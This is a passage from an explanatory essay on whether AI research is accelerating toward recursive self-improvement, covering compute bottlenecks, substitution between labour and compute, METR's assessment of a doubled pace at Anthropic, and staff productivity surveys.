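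Training compute may be a separate limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers. It leaves out both kinds of bottleneck and warns that its model can't show when they would stop an explosion.

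Davidson expects σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1. With 100 times the labour, these two values give 6 and 10 times the output respectively, so a bottleneck of this kind would be mild at first. With 100,000 times the labour, they give about 20 and 316 times the output. He estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

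Neither side has much data. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate rests on weaker evidence than most people realise, and called for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper than using people, and would let a company increase a team's labour 100-fold, which it could hardly do with people.

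### Has AI research sped up?

If the bottleneck were already severe, better AI assistants should have done little for the pace of progress. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concluded that feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself without more people or hardware. Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors multiplied three quantities, which must come to more than 1:

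- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- The effect of capability on research is unknown, but it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Each extra point on the index therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over that period, Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham's team think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect to grow as models improve.

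Naam reached a similar conclusion that month. As Noahpinion summarises his case, OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short stretches of research, further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money, and there was no sign yet that progress had sped up. Anthropic had reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace.

The doubled pace that METR reported in November contradicts Naam's last claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) based its estimate on internal benchmark scores, including those of three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez gives METR's wider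 range for the true speedup as 1.3 to 3. She adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's algorithms improved even faster than the scores. Across the industry, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, or about 2.2 doublings, and a yearly tripling of efficiency adds about 1.6. If each doubling of either one adds the same amount to the score, progress 1.9 times as fast would take about 7.2 doublings a year instead of 3.8. Since the growth of training compute had not sped up, algorithms would have had to supply about 5 of those doublings, three times as many as before. A ceiling of 2, as in the table's first row, would have ruled that out. But the industry's averages may not fit Anthropic, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out that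 the company expanded its experimental compute.

METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The analysis behind this is among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis would help most in deciding whether compute is the limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing the causes could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

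Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic already has.

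Staff impressions suggest a much larger change than the benchmark trend does. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham's rule, that doubling would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But these figures came from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. In METR's own survey of technical workers (2026), the median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable but 3 times as fast.

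Even if the staff are right about a 12-fold gain in productivity, research output would grow less than 12-fold if compute stayed fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, output would be about 3.5 times as high at σ = 1 and only 1.8 times as high at σ = 0.5. A doubled pace could therefore reflect a huge gain in labour productivity that is heavily limited by compute, or a much smaller gain that is less limited by it.

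According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up while the price of each unit of progress has risen. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, Anthropic will need to keep increasing its research effort just to maintain its present pace.

### When understanding pays

Automated researchers make thought less scarce, but they run on processors that could be running experiments instead. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks the agents' work is worth the processors, although the share may have started out tiny.

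The value of thinking harder before a trial depends on what the trial costs. Suppose some analysis cuts the number of trials needed from 100 to 20. If a trial costs 20 cents, the analysis saves $16, and an agent might as well run all 100. If a trial costs $100,000, the same analysis saves $8 million. Because understanding replaces trials, it matters little for five-minute runs on a small model and a great deal for large runs.

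Whitfill and Wu's model includes a parameter for one kind of understanding, the ability to predict the results of large runs from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the frontier's size are good enough, a company can run 1,000 of them for the price of one full-sized run. A fixed advantage doesn't remove the ceiling when σ is below 1, but one that keeps growing could. To keep increasing it, researchers would have to learn which results carry over to larger models and how to correct those that don't. Automated researchers would therefore have to understand more than people do now to get around a shortage of compute in this way.
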